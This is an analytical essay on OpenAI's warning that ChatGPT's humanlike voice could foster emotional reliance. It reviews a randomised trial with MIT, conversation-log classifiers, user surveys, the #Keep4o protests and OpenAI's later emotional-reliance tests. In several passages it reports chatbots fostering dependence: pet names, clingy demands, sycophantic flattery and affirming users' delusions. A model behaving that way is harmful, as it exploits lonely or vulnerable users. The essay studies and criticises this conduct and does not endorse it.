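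Heavy users of ChatGPT can be lonelier on average than light users even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 100 people all start the month at 2 on the loneliness scale. During the month, 20 of them lose a job or go through a break-up and finish at 3, while the other 80 stay at 2. Fifteen of those 20 start talking to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day, as do 20 of the other 80, and everyone else talks to it for five. The 35 heavy users will have an average loneliness of 2.43, and the 65 light users 2.08.

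Now suppose a coin toss had decided whether each of these 100 people typed or talked. Each group would get about ten of the people who had a bad month, so both would average about 2.2. The comparison would correctly show that voice made no difference.

The example shows only that the correlation can't settle whether ChatGPT is harmful. Jason Phang of OpenAI, one of the authors, told Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study", and MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that another author, Cathy Mengying Fang, was wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily do harm. Fortune (2025) nevertheless opened its report by saying that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier. Platformer wrote that the studies suggested lonely people were more likely to seek bonds with bots. The trial hadn't established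 either claim.

A longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, has since followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found some evidence that loneliness and chatbot use each predict the other. People who felt less connected on a broad measure of social connection went on to use social chatbots more. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. Hedrih (2026) put this second result in the headline, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, but it depends on the measure. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so other changes in people's lives could explain part of either pattern.

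### Who had worse outcomes

In the first version of the paper, people with stronger tendencies towards emotional attachment ended up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. According to OpenAI's joint statement, people who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life were also more likely to experience negative effects. In the revised version of the paper, trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it (roughly, wanting it as a friend) were both associated with greater dependence and more problematic use.

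These are correlations too, and the characteristics involved may not all be fixed. A general tendency to become attached probably existed before the trial. Trust in ChatGPT might cause dependence, but it could also grow as someone comes to depend on the chatbot, so it would be premature to screen users for high trust and treat them as vulnerable.

The link with trust still matters for the 2024 warning because other research had suggested that trust and attachment might have different causes. In the trial, at least, the same people tended to show both trust and dependence.

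### What the trial means for the warning

OpenAI began this research with a hypothesis close to its warning. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote that they expected real-time speech to lead to more emotional use than text and to affect people's well-being more. The trial offered little support for this. On average, text users' messages contained more emotional cues than voice users' did. This may be partly because spoken conversations contain many short turns, such as "yeah, go on", that carry no emotion and lower the average.

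The trial supports some parts of OpenAI's warning better than others. The voice versions led people to spend more time with ChatGPT, and those who spent the most time scored higher on dependence and socialised less, as OpenAI had feared. But the randomised part of the trial supports only the claim that voice increased time spent, not that the extra time caused these outcomes. The revised paper found no significant effect of voice on dependence.

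The null result is evidence against a large average effect. By the usual formula, a trial with about 327 people per version has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and adjusting for starting scores should make it more sensitive. So if the engaging voice had made typical users much more dependent within a month, Fang and colleagues would probably have noticed.

The trial could easily have missed a serious harm to a few people. If one user in 100 were vulnerable to the engaging voice, about three such people in the trial would have used it. Even if each of them rose by three points on the dependence scale, the group's average would rise by only 0.03 points.

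The timing of the first dependence measurement further weakens the null result. The researchers took it after participants had used the chatbot for a week, presumably because people can't say how much they miss something they haven't tried. The average score at that point was 1.45 out of 5. If the engaging voice had made people more dependent in the first few days, their starting scores would already have included that effect, and adjusting for those scores would have removed some of it.

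The trial also did not isolate the sound of the voice. Text users got ChatGPT's default behaviour, while the two voice groups got versions with special instructions, one neutral and one engaging, so voice and text differed in personality as well as medium. The two voices also differed in both what they said and how they said it. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving text users the same neutral and engaging instructions. Because of the special instructions, nobody in the trial used Advanced Voice Mode exactly as OpenAI sold it.

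### A few minutes a day, for pay

Participants received $100 and mostly did what they were asked. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. A Plus subscriber who used the full hour a day that OpenAI allowed soon after the release would have passed that total on the third day. Only a minority went far beyond the required time, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes a day, so "prolonged" use in this trial would be light use for someone who really depended on the voice.

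Participants were also paid and required to complete a daily session, which gave them all reasons other than attachment to return. The routine may even have weakened attachment, because people rarely miss a daily chore when it ends.

Dropout could also have distorted the results. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. Randomisation makes groups comparable at the start, but they can stop being comparable if different kinds of people leave each one. For example, if lonely participants found the neutral voice cold and gave up, that voice would seem better for users than it was.

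The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version of ChatGPT was better or worse for people than no chatbot. Loneliness fell very slightly across all the groups, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues acknowledged that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The timing matters less for comparing voice with text, since everyone had the same holidays.

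Guingrich and Graziano (2025) later included that comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a 21-day trial with 183 people and a control group that did not use a chatbot. They also examined whether seeing the chatbot as human helped explain its social effects, the mechanism OpenAI had suggested. But the chatbot communicated only by text, so the trial, like the 12-month study, can't show whether a voice adds to the risk.

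The trial also lasted just four weeks, and emotional reliance may take months to develop. It therefore only partly provided the longer-term research that OpenAI called for in the GPT-4o system card.

### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI deserves credit for the trial. It let academics study whether its product caused harm, published the unflattering correlation with heavy use, and put its own staff's names on the paper. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes an inconvenient outcome harder to hide. Platformer's columnist compared OpenAI favourably with Meta, which in his view had done far less of this kind of research since a whistleblower's disclosures.

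Neither OpenAI nor the researchers announced any change to the voice product in response to the trial. In the joint statement, OpenAI wrote that it was updating its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to be clearer about ChatGPT's intended behaviour and limitations. It did not mention a time limit, a break reminder or a different voice. OpenAI also advised against generalising from the results. Fang and colleagues called for more research on whether chatbots can handle emotional conversations without making people dependent or replacing human relationships.

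Sandhini Agarwal, one of the OpenAI researchers, seemed to regard the findings as more relevant to other products. She told Platformer that ChatGPT was "very much geared as a knowledge worker and a tool for work", and that the research was meant to encourage the industry to consider well-being as it designed more personal companions. That distinction is less convincing because OpenAI had warned seven months earlier that people might form social relationships with its own product.

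The results suggested an experiment OpenAI could try. It could have given half of its heavy voice users a reminder after a certain number of minutes and checked whether they became less dependent. Platformer proposed reminders for people who spend several hours a day in an app. The experiment would have been an easy way to test whether heavy use caused the dependence it was correlated with, and it would have studied heavy users, whom the trial had mostly missed.

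The trial gave OpenAI much less reason to make the voice flatter. According to the joint statement, a more engaging voice "did not lead to more negative outcomes" than the neutral voice or text. But the trial did not test the upgraded voice that OpenAI released eleven weeks later, and participants used the most expressive voice it did test for about six minutes a day.

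## What real use showed: logs, surveys and users' own accounts

The four-week trial included few people who used ChatGPT's voice heavily, so OpenAI also looked for them by analysing more than three million real conversations, most of them from late 2024, and surveying about 4,000 users. Emotional language was far more common in voice conversations than in typed ones, and a small group of users accounted for much of it. Users showed more striking signs of attachment in August 2025, when they protested after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from most ChatGPT users, but those protests seem to have been mainly about text.

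### Three million conversations that nobody read

Phang and colleagues wanted to measure "affective use", or turning to a chatbot for emotional reasons such as comfort or company. Reading people's private conversations would have been intrusive, so they had a language model sort them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which instructed the model to answer one question about a conversation. They drew the questions from earlier research and from data that included testers' conversations from GPT-4o's red teaming.

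Five broad classifiers first checked each conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, signs of dependence and remarks about self-worth. If one of these came back positive, the model ran the narrower classifiers linked to it; otherwise it recorded a "no" for them. Of the 20 narrower classifiers, twelve covered what the user said, six what ChatGPT said, and two an exchange between them.

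| Classifier | Whose words | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Affectionate language | User's | "Thank you for being here" |
| Attributing human qualities | User's | "You always know how to make me feel better" |
| Eagerness for future interactions | User's | "Can't wait to talk to you again tomorrow" |
| Distress from unavailability | User's | Frustration or anxiety when the chatbot is down or slow |
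| Pet name | ChatGPT's | "Honey", "sweetie" or "baby" |
| Demands | ChatGPT's | Neediness or clinginess towards the user |

The system kept the labels with an internal user number but did not store the conversations for the study. It produced about 36 million labels, or roughly 12 per conversation. In its public summary, OpenAI described this as an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which makes the sample sound much bigger than it was.

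Most of these cues are weak evidence of harm. Many people would say "thank you for being here" to a chatbot and never think about it again, and a novelist dictating a love scene might set off several classifiers. Since the study kept no text, nobody could check the doubtful cases. The researchers had tested each classifier on only a small set of examples, and they presented the results as a rough description of how people talk to ChatGPT. They analysed only English transcripts, not audio, so a sob or a tender tone went uncounted, as in the system card tests.

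Even so, OpenAI now had counts, which the system card had lacked.

### Voice against text

The comparison of voice with text used a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones, which fits OpenAI's warning better than anything else it found in real use.

However, the counting method may have widened the gap. The researchers marked a whole conversation as positive if any one message in it was positive, so longer conversations had more chances to be marked, and spoken conversations tend to consist of many short turns. If every message, typed or spoken, had a 1% chance of setting off a classifier, a five-message conversation would be positive 4.9% of the time and a 20-message conversation 18.2% of the time. The longer conversation would be positive nearly four times as often even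 if people were equally emotional in both. Phang and colleagues acknowledged this bias and included an analysis that adjusts for it, but the figure of three to ten times is based on counting whole conversations.

People also chose whether to type or speak. Someone might type when she needs a spreadsheet formula and press the voice button when she can't sleep. Phang and colleagues thought such choices probably explained why voice users talked more emotionally in real use, because they found no clear sign of this difference in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random. That seems right to me, though people paid to talk to a chatbot may not open up much in either medium.

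Standard Voice Mode, the older chain of three models, set off the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode did. This fits poorly with the warning, since you would expect the opposite if a humanlike sound were the main thing that drew out emotion. The researchers suggested that people were not yet used to the newer voice, which is plausible because most subscribers had only had it for a few weeks.

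Even if lonely people seek out the voice, it could still be unsafe. It would also be the part of ChatGPT where OpenAI was most likely to find them, so it would be a sensible place to try a safeguard first.

### A small group of heavy users

For the main analysis, OpenAI compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode with a group of heavy users. People entered the heavy-user group if they were among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study, and they stayed in it until the end. Because both groups used voice, the comparison shows what was associated with heavy use but can't show whether speaking has effects that typing doesn't.

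Heavy users set off every classifier more often than the random sample. For some classifiers the rate was more than double, and the examples the researchers gave were all things ChatGPT did: calling the user by a pet name, expressing a desire and making demands. Users may have asked for this, perhaps by setting up a romantic role-play, or the model may have drifted into it over a long conversation. People who had written Custom Instructions showed much the same pattern as people who hadn't, so standing instructions probably don't explain it, though users could still have asked aloud.

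The researchers then examined about 6,000 heavy voice users who mostly spoke English. For most of the classifiers of emotional conversation, the majority of these users had very few conversations flagged, often less than 1%. The share rose sharply only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people it passed 50%.

An average hides this kind of pattern. If 5,400 of the 6,000 used affectionate language in 1% of their conversations and the other 600 used it in 40%, the average would be 4.9%, which matches neither group. If 60 people in the second group then went from 40% to 80%, the average would rise only to 5.3%, even though something might have gone badly wrong in their lives. The change wouldn't be visible at all in a sample of all ChatGPT users.

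OpenAI summarized its findings by saying that emotional engagement was "rare in real-world usage". This fairly describes conversations, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about people. A man who has 50 conversations a week with ChatGPT about his job and one about his divorce adds very little to the emotional total, although he does turn to it for comfort. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites polling in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. The poll came almost two years later and covered other chatbots too, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and both could easily be true.

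OpenAI also followed the heavy users over three months, closer to the longer study it had promised. For those active on at least 14 days, about half the group, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each cue. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and a few sloped up. Some decline was likely anyway, because people entered the group on a day when they had talked an exceptional amount, which may well have been an emotional day.

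The rising lines are the worrying ones. Growing dependence would produce them in the logs, but so would a bereavement. Phang and colleagues said they didn't know enough about the users to tell whether the model's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the change. An experiment could have helped, for instance by giving some of these users a plainer voice. But the researchers thought people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is a good principle, and it rules out varying the voice without telling customers.

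### What users said when OpenAI asked

In mid-November 2024 OpenAI showed both groups an 11-question pop-up survey and got 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from heavy users. For most questions, people rated how much they agreed with a statement such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Both groups said ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. Both also seemed sensitive to changes in the model, including its voice and personality. Heavy users reported slightly more distress about such changes, a result OpenAI published five months before it withdrew GPT-4o.

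The survey probably missed some of the people it was most meant to reach. It appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode had started on phones and was just reaching the web. Anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone would never have seen the survey, and people who did see it didn't have to answer.

The researchers could match survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend used more affectionate language, and more often sought support and attributed human qualities to it. Two quite different methods therefore picked out similar people, which gives some confidence in the classifiers but doesn't show whether the friendship harmed those people. The researchers asked what ChatGPT meant to them, but nobody had measured how lonely they were before they started using it.

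### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People began protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected every English-language post with the hashtag that the social network X returned for 6 to 14 August. Removing advertisements and duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them and checked each for ten themes, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get more work done. A post could have several themes or none.

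About 27% of the posts expressed a relationship with GPT-4o and about 13% a practical dependence on it, with 6% expressing both. Lai reports that 41% had at least one of the ten themes, but these two categories cover only 34%, so at least one theme apparently counted towards neither. More than half the posts had none of the themes, even though everyone was writing under a slogan about keeping the model.

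Some of the posts about a relationship almost certainly express grief. One user, who had named the model Hugh, wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another said of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These posts are much clearer evidence of attachment than the tester's farewell in the system card. People also described benefits, and one credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. If distress at losing the model counts as evidence of harm, claims like that deserve some weight too.

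Other people missed GPT-4o as a tool. One described it as "my partner in my creative business" and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Many found GPT-5 less creative or disliked its manner.

Many users were also angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They were not clearly more likely to use the language of friendship or grief. Lai calls this an association, but it suggests that the protest had at least two sources. One was the emotional reliance OpenAI had warned about, and the other was anger at losing a product they had paid for, which people can feel without being dependent on it.

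We can't estimate from these posts how common attachment was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and those who didn't mind the change had no reason to post under the hashtag. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Nearly 40% of the replies went to Sam Altman, so many of the users were trying to change his mind. Lai also points out that people may exaggerate their grief for an audience. The sample ends in mid-August 2025, before OpenAI later retired the model and users could no longer hope for a quick reversal.

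### Before and after an update

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues had a better measure of the reaction, because they also looked at what people wrote beforehand. According to Boles, they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to ChatGPT and Replika. They compared the 30 days before and after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and did the same for the arrival of GPT-5.

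| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased on both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Negative posts rose about half as much on the ChatGPT forum as on the Replika forum, which is still a large increase for a product sold as a general assistant.

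The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused most of the extra unhappiness. It is less clear how much of that came from attachment, since a negative post about GPT-5 might be a complaint about bad code. An update can also change who posts, by bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. The study can't show what made people attached. De Freitas suspects a combination of the apps' design and personal differences, such as having fewer friends offline.

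The 15% figure for mental health is a share of the posts about attachment-related loss, not of ChatGPT users or all posts on the forum. The researchers counted words and phrases such as "depressed" and "can't cope" and did not assess anyone clinically. Still, a company that saw those phrases after changing a product would have good reason to look further.

De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people security and make them more resilient, so he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. But he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next. Liesel Sharabi had raised much the same concern in June 2024. Yet OpenAI's warning didn't address what would happen to attached users when the company replaced the model, which is something OpenAI controls completely. Even without knowing more about what causes attachment, it could have given them notice or kept the old model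 available for a few months.

Individual stories can show what a serious case looks like. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* opens with Micky Small, a 54-year-old in Los Angeles who went to the beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a fellow writer named Aven, but nobody came. Her story is one of several CBS tells about ChatGPT users with delusions, which it explains can develop when a chatbot affirms or encourages imaginary ideas. Such cases deserve attention even if they are very rare, but reporters look for striking ones, so their stories can't be used to estimate a rate. A delusion is also a different problem from dependence.

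### Was it the voice?

OpenAI had said that audio might heighten the risk, so it matters whether the people grieving for GPT-4o had been talking to it or typing. Neither study of public posts shows which. Neither Lai's ten themes nor the Harvard researchers' categories (mood, emotion, loss and mental health) separate voice from text.

The product record suggests fairly strongly, though, that the people who noticed GPT-4o's removal were those who typed, and perhaps those who used Standard Voice, which read out whatever the text model had written. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o as the model that wrote ChatGPT's replies, but Advanced Voice Mode kept using a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, as Willison noted. Someone who only ever used that voice had presumably lost very little. The complaints fit this, because people in the posts Lai quotes miss GPT-4o's warmth, creativity and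 character, all of which come across in writing.

Around the same time as the protest over the text model, users also protested the planned retirement of Standard Voice, the older and less humanlike of the two voices. In the logs, Standard Voice had also drawn slightly more emotional conversation than the newer voice.

None of this refutes the warning. OpenAI claimed that a humanlike voice could add to the risk, and it might, even if some people become emotionally reliant through text alone. Advanced Voice Mode's users also had no comparable sudden loss in August 2025, so they had less reason to express any attachment publicly. But I think the evidence from real use should make us less confident that the sound of the voice was the main danger, because what ChatGPT wrote, and how consistently it wrote it, seems to have mattered at least as much.

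OpenAI could probably have settled part of this from its own records. When it restored GPT-4o, some users went back to it straight away. The company could have checked whether they had used voice for more of their conversation in July than people who were content to stay with GPT-5.

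## Emotional reliance becomes a tested category for text models

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, partly to stop it from encouraging emotional dependence. On 27 October, more than 14 months after the GPT-4o warning, the company published a test for emotional reliance and the model's scores before and after the update. By OpenAI's own measures, the model improved a great deal. But both the update and the test dealt with text, and OpenAI did not mention the 2024 warning among its reasons for the work.

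### A definition, and two replies

OpenAI left emotional reliance undefined in the GPT-4o card. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) now separates healthy engagement from patterns such as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations. Chatting with ChatGPT after dinner with friends would count as healthy, but repeatedly cancelling those dinners to chat probably wouldn't.

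To address emotional reliance, OpenAI trained the model to reply differently. It wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad ways to answer. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the wider project, which also covered suicide, psychosis and mania. Some wrote ideal answers and others rated replies. OpenAI also stated more explicitly in its Model Spec that its models should support users' relationships with other people.

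The company published one example of a good reply about reliance. A user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them and says, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It adds that people can surprise and challenge you in ways a screen can't, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

OpenAI published no failing reply to go with it, but its guidance suggests what one could look like. Suppose ChatGPT had answered, "I feel the same about you. People will only let you down, so stay and talk to me tonight." This reply disparages the user's other relationships and pressures the user to stay. It also breaks a rule that OpenAI later stated in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age.

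The good reply is still quite humanlike. ChatGPT says it is "really glad", offers to be there at any time and ends with a question that invites the user to keep talking. In 2024 OpenAI had put anthropomorphism and emotional reliance under one heading. A year later it was discouraging dependence while letting the model talk like a friend. That choice is defensible, since a lonely person may not listen to advice that sounds impersonal.

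### How the test works

OpenAI described the test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI takes a difficult conversation based on real use of ChatGPT, usually one with many turns.
2. The model under test writes the next reply.
3. A second language model checks that reply against OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence.
4. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies in which the grading model finds no breach.

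The earlier turns often include bad replies from older models. For example, ChatGPT may already have told the user that it loves them, and the new model has to change course without being cruel.

The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, so failures fell from about 49% of replies to about 2%. OpenAI built the test after it had released the August version.

The jump is large partly because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which guarantees those models a poor score. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made only from the first model's failures, the first would score close to 0 and the second close to 1, though neither is better. OpenAI also used the taxonomies both to train the model and to track its progress, so a high score mainly shows that the model learned what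 OpenAI was training it to do.

Two other results suggest that the improvement was real but smaller. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidance on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in recent live traffic. It didn't publish the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 10% to 2% or from 1% to 0.2%. Clinicians reviewed 507 replies to conversations showing signs of reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

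The clinicians' figure is lower than the automated test would suggest. Failures on that test fell by 95% compared with the August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had already said was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so the drop from GPT-4o should be even larger. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations or been stricter than the grading model. They also disagreed among themselves, with pairs of experts reaching the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time across the three subjects OpenAI studied. The 97% score therefore means that replies almost always complied with OpenAI's policy, but psychologists might not approve of 97% of them.

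According to the addendum, the grader checks only for disallowed content, although OpenAI described the result in its post as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behavior". A reply such as "I am a computer program. Please speak to a person" would presumably pass because it doesn't encourage dependence, but it might hurt someone who had just admitted to being lonely.

### How many users showed signs of reliance

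OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

If 0.15% is right, OpenAI's earlier research probably included few such people, if any. A random group of 65 users, the size of the last group of GPT-4o red teamers, would have had about a 9% chance of including even one. The 981-participant trial with the MIT Media Lab would have included one or two.

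The estimate could easily be wrong, as OpenAI acknowledged, because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are attached, and that the detector finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07% of everybody else, that adds about 700 people, for a total of 0.15%. Nearly half of the people flagged would be false positives, and the detector would have missed 200 people who are attached. OpenAI didn't publish error rates for its detector, so outsiders can't correct the figure.

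A weekly snapshot also can't distinguish temporary reliance from a lasting habit, so someone who leans on ChatGPT for two weeks after a break-up counts the same as someone who has given up on other people. The figure is mainly useful as a rough estimate of scale. Reliance seems to affect a small share of users, but that is still a large number of people.

### Worst cases and live conversations

OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance in its standard tests of future models, and did so with its next release, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 Instant usually replies straight away, while GPT-5.1 Thinking reasons at length before it answers. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, distinguished between offline evaluations and online measurements.

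Offline evaluations are tests like the one above, run on a fixed set of conversations that OpenAI describes as close to a "worst case". Online measurements come from live use. In an A/B test before the full release, OpenAI gave some users the new models, kept others on the old ones, and compared how often each model replied badly.

| Comparison | Offline score | Early online result |
|---|---|---|
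| GPT-5.1 Instant with GPT-5 Instant (October) | Worse: 0.945 against 0.986 | Worse, with low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant with GPT-5 Instant (August) | Better: 0.945 against 0.688 | Better |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking | Worse: 0.785 against 0.812 | Better, with high confidence |

The two methods gave conflicting results for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both could be right, because a model can improve in ordinary conversations while getting slightly worse in extreme ones. If most of the harm falls on a few people in very long, intense conversations, the offline result is more worrying.

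Online measurement has the advantage of using real people, but it needs a very large number of them. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 300 in a million messages show signs of attachment. If one model answers 5% of those badly and another 7%, they give 15 and 21 bad replies, a difference that chance could easily produce. An A/B test of that size would probably fail to detect that the second model was 40% worse.

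OpenAI called the decline in GPT-5.1 Instant's offline score "slight". It was small in absolute terms, but failures rose from 1.4% of replies to 5.5%, nearly four times as many. OpenAI had introduced the model as more conversational than its predecessor, which might be related, though the company did not connect the two. OpenAI now measured the risk before release, which it hadn't done in 2024, but it released GPT-5.1 despite the worse result and said it was investigating.

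The same model also received different scores in different documents. The August version of GPT-5 Instant got 0.507 in October's document and 0.688 in November's. OpenAI had warned that the new test might evolve. The update still looks like a clear improvement, but by 30 points over the November score instead of 47 over the October one. Scores from different documents should not be plotted on one graph.

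### Simulated users in 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI had replaced its fixed test conversations for emotional reliance with simulated ones, because its models were doing too well on the older tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "adversarial user simulations", in which an artificial user responds to whatever the model says, so each conversation can take a different course. The grader checks every reply, not only the last, and the test can catch a model that starts sensibly but later becomes clingy. The method resembles the automated test of humanlike behaviour that Ibrahim and colleagues had published the year before.

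OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, adds scores for the models most people use in ChatGPT. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Published | Share of replies that complied with the policy on emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.857; GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.953; GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.985; GPT-5.5 0.915; GPT-5.6 Sol 0.953, Terra 0.976, Luna 0.957 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant 0.987; GPT-5.5 Instant 0.965, then 0.988 (May) and 0.989 (June); GPT-5.6 Sol 0.961, Luna 0.965 |

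Newer models did not always do better. Failures rose from 1.5% of replies for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 8.5% for GPT-5.5, then fell again. GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users in August, though it scored lower than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI judged the two broadly comparable and saw no increase in bad replies about emotional reliance when it tried the new model with real users.

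Even with a score of 0.961, failures could add up over a long conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.961^20). At 0.989, the chance would be about 20%. Failures probably cluster in the same few conversations, which would lower both figures, and the scores come from deliberately difficult cases.

In September OpenAI reported that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated conversations, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so the September results may not apply to the versions now in use.

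OpenAI also holds its models to a stricter standard with users it believes may be under 18. The models should refuse romantic role-play with these users and should not present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on a separate set of difficult conversations for this group. The model it replaced scored 0.937, but the difference was not statistically significant.

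Stamatis and Hull (2026) object that safety tests for mental health rely mainly on small sets of simulated conversations, and that nobody knows how these relate to real use. They work for Slingshot AI, which has its own chatbot for mental health support, so they have an interest in finding fault with general-purpose models, but their objection is fair. OpenAI has partly addressed it by also checking live traffic. In July it tried a method between simulation and live monitoring, in which GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the last reply in real conversations people had with GPT-5.5. The only significant changes OpenAI found were in sexual content and mental health.

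None of these methods tracks a user over months. Someone who has a pleasant, harmless conversation with ChatGPT every night for a year, and gradually stops ringing anyone, might never receive a reply that fails these tests. OpenAI has since worked on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but that work covers only self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance.

### Did the 2024 warning lead to the test?

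OpenAI's stated reasons were about distress in general. On 2 September 2025, it set out plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, where it wrote that people turn to ChatGPT "in the most difficult of moments". In another post from that period, it admitted that at times "our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". In October, it wrote that with so many users, some conversations will inevitably involve mental distress.

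The company was also under considerable pressure that year. In late April it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or excessively flattering. Its removal of GPT-4o in August drew protests. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI published its 120-day plan a week later.

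OpenAI says it announced at GPT-5's launch on 7 August that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The protests began after that announcement and the Raines sued nearly three weeks after it, so neither can have started the work, though they may well have sped it up or changed its priorities. OpenAI could also have known about individual deaths before anyone sued. The sycophancy episode, the trial with MIT and the 2024 warning all came early enough to have prompted the work.

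The strongest argument that the warning mattered is that concern about voice led to research, which gave OpenAI a concept it could later turn into a test. According to the New York Times, Advanced Voice Mode inspired the company's first study of users' emotional well-being. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that its taxonomy for emotional reliance was "building on our prior work", most likely meaning that study. OpenAI had also used the phrase "emotional reliance" in its 2024 warning.

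But if the warning had been the main cause, OpenAI would probably have started with voice, and sooner. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, a year after the warning, without this test. When OpenAI did introduce the test, it did so alongside tests for psychosis, mania and suicide, which the 2024 passage on emotional reliance hadn't mentioned. This fits a response to reports of users in crisis much better than a response to OpenAI's earlier concerns about humanlike speech.

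OpenAI would probably have tightened its mental health safeguards in autumn 2025 even if it had never published the warning. It is less clear that it would have made emotional reliance a separate category, a decision that the earlier research probably influenced. But that influence wouldn't show that publishing the warning mattered, because concern inside the company could have led to both the warning and the research. The public dates can't settle the question, though OpenAI's planning documents might.

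### What the update left out

The October update did not cover Advanced Voice Mode, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI's scores compare two versions of GPT-5 Instant. The addendum includes tests with images but none with audio, and the accompanying post doesn't mention voice. Advanced Voice Mode still ran on a separate, older model, so retraining GPT-5 Instant would not have changed how voice mode replied to a lonely user.

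People who used the older Standard Voice Mode may have received the new protection before users of the more humanlike voice, because the older mode read out replies written by a text model.

OpenAI had also added reminders to take a break during long sessions and begun passing sensitive conversations to safer models. Both measures could have applied to voice, but the company didn't say whether they did. Passing a live conversation to a slower model would have been awkward in a product people liked for its quick answers.

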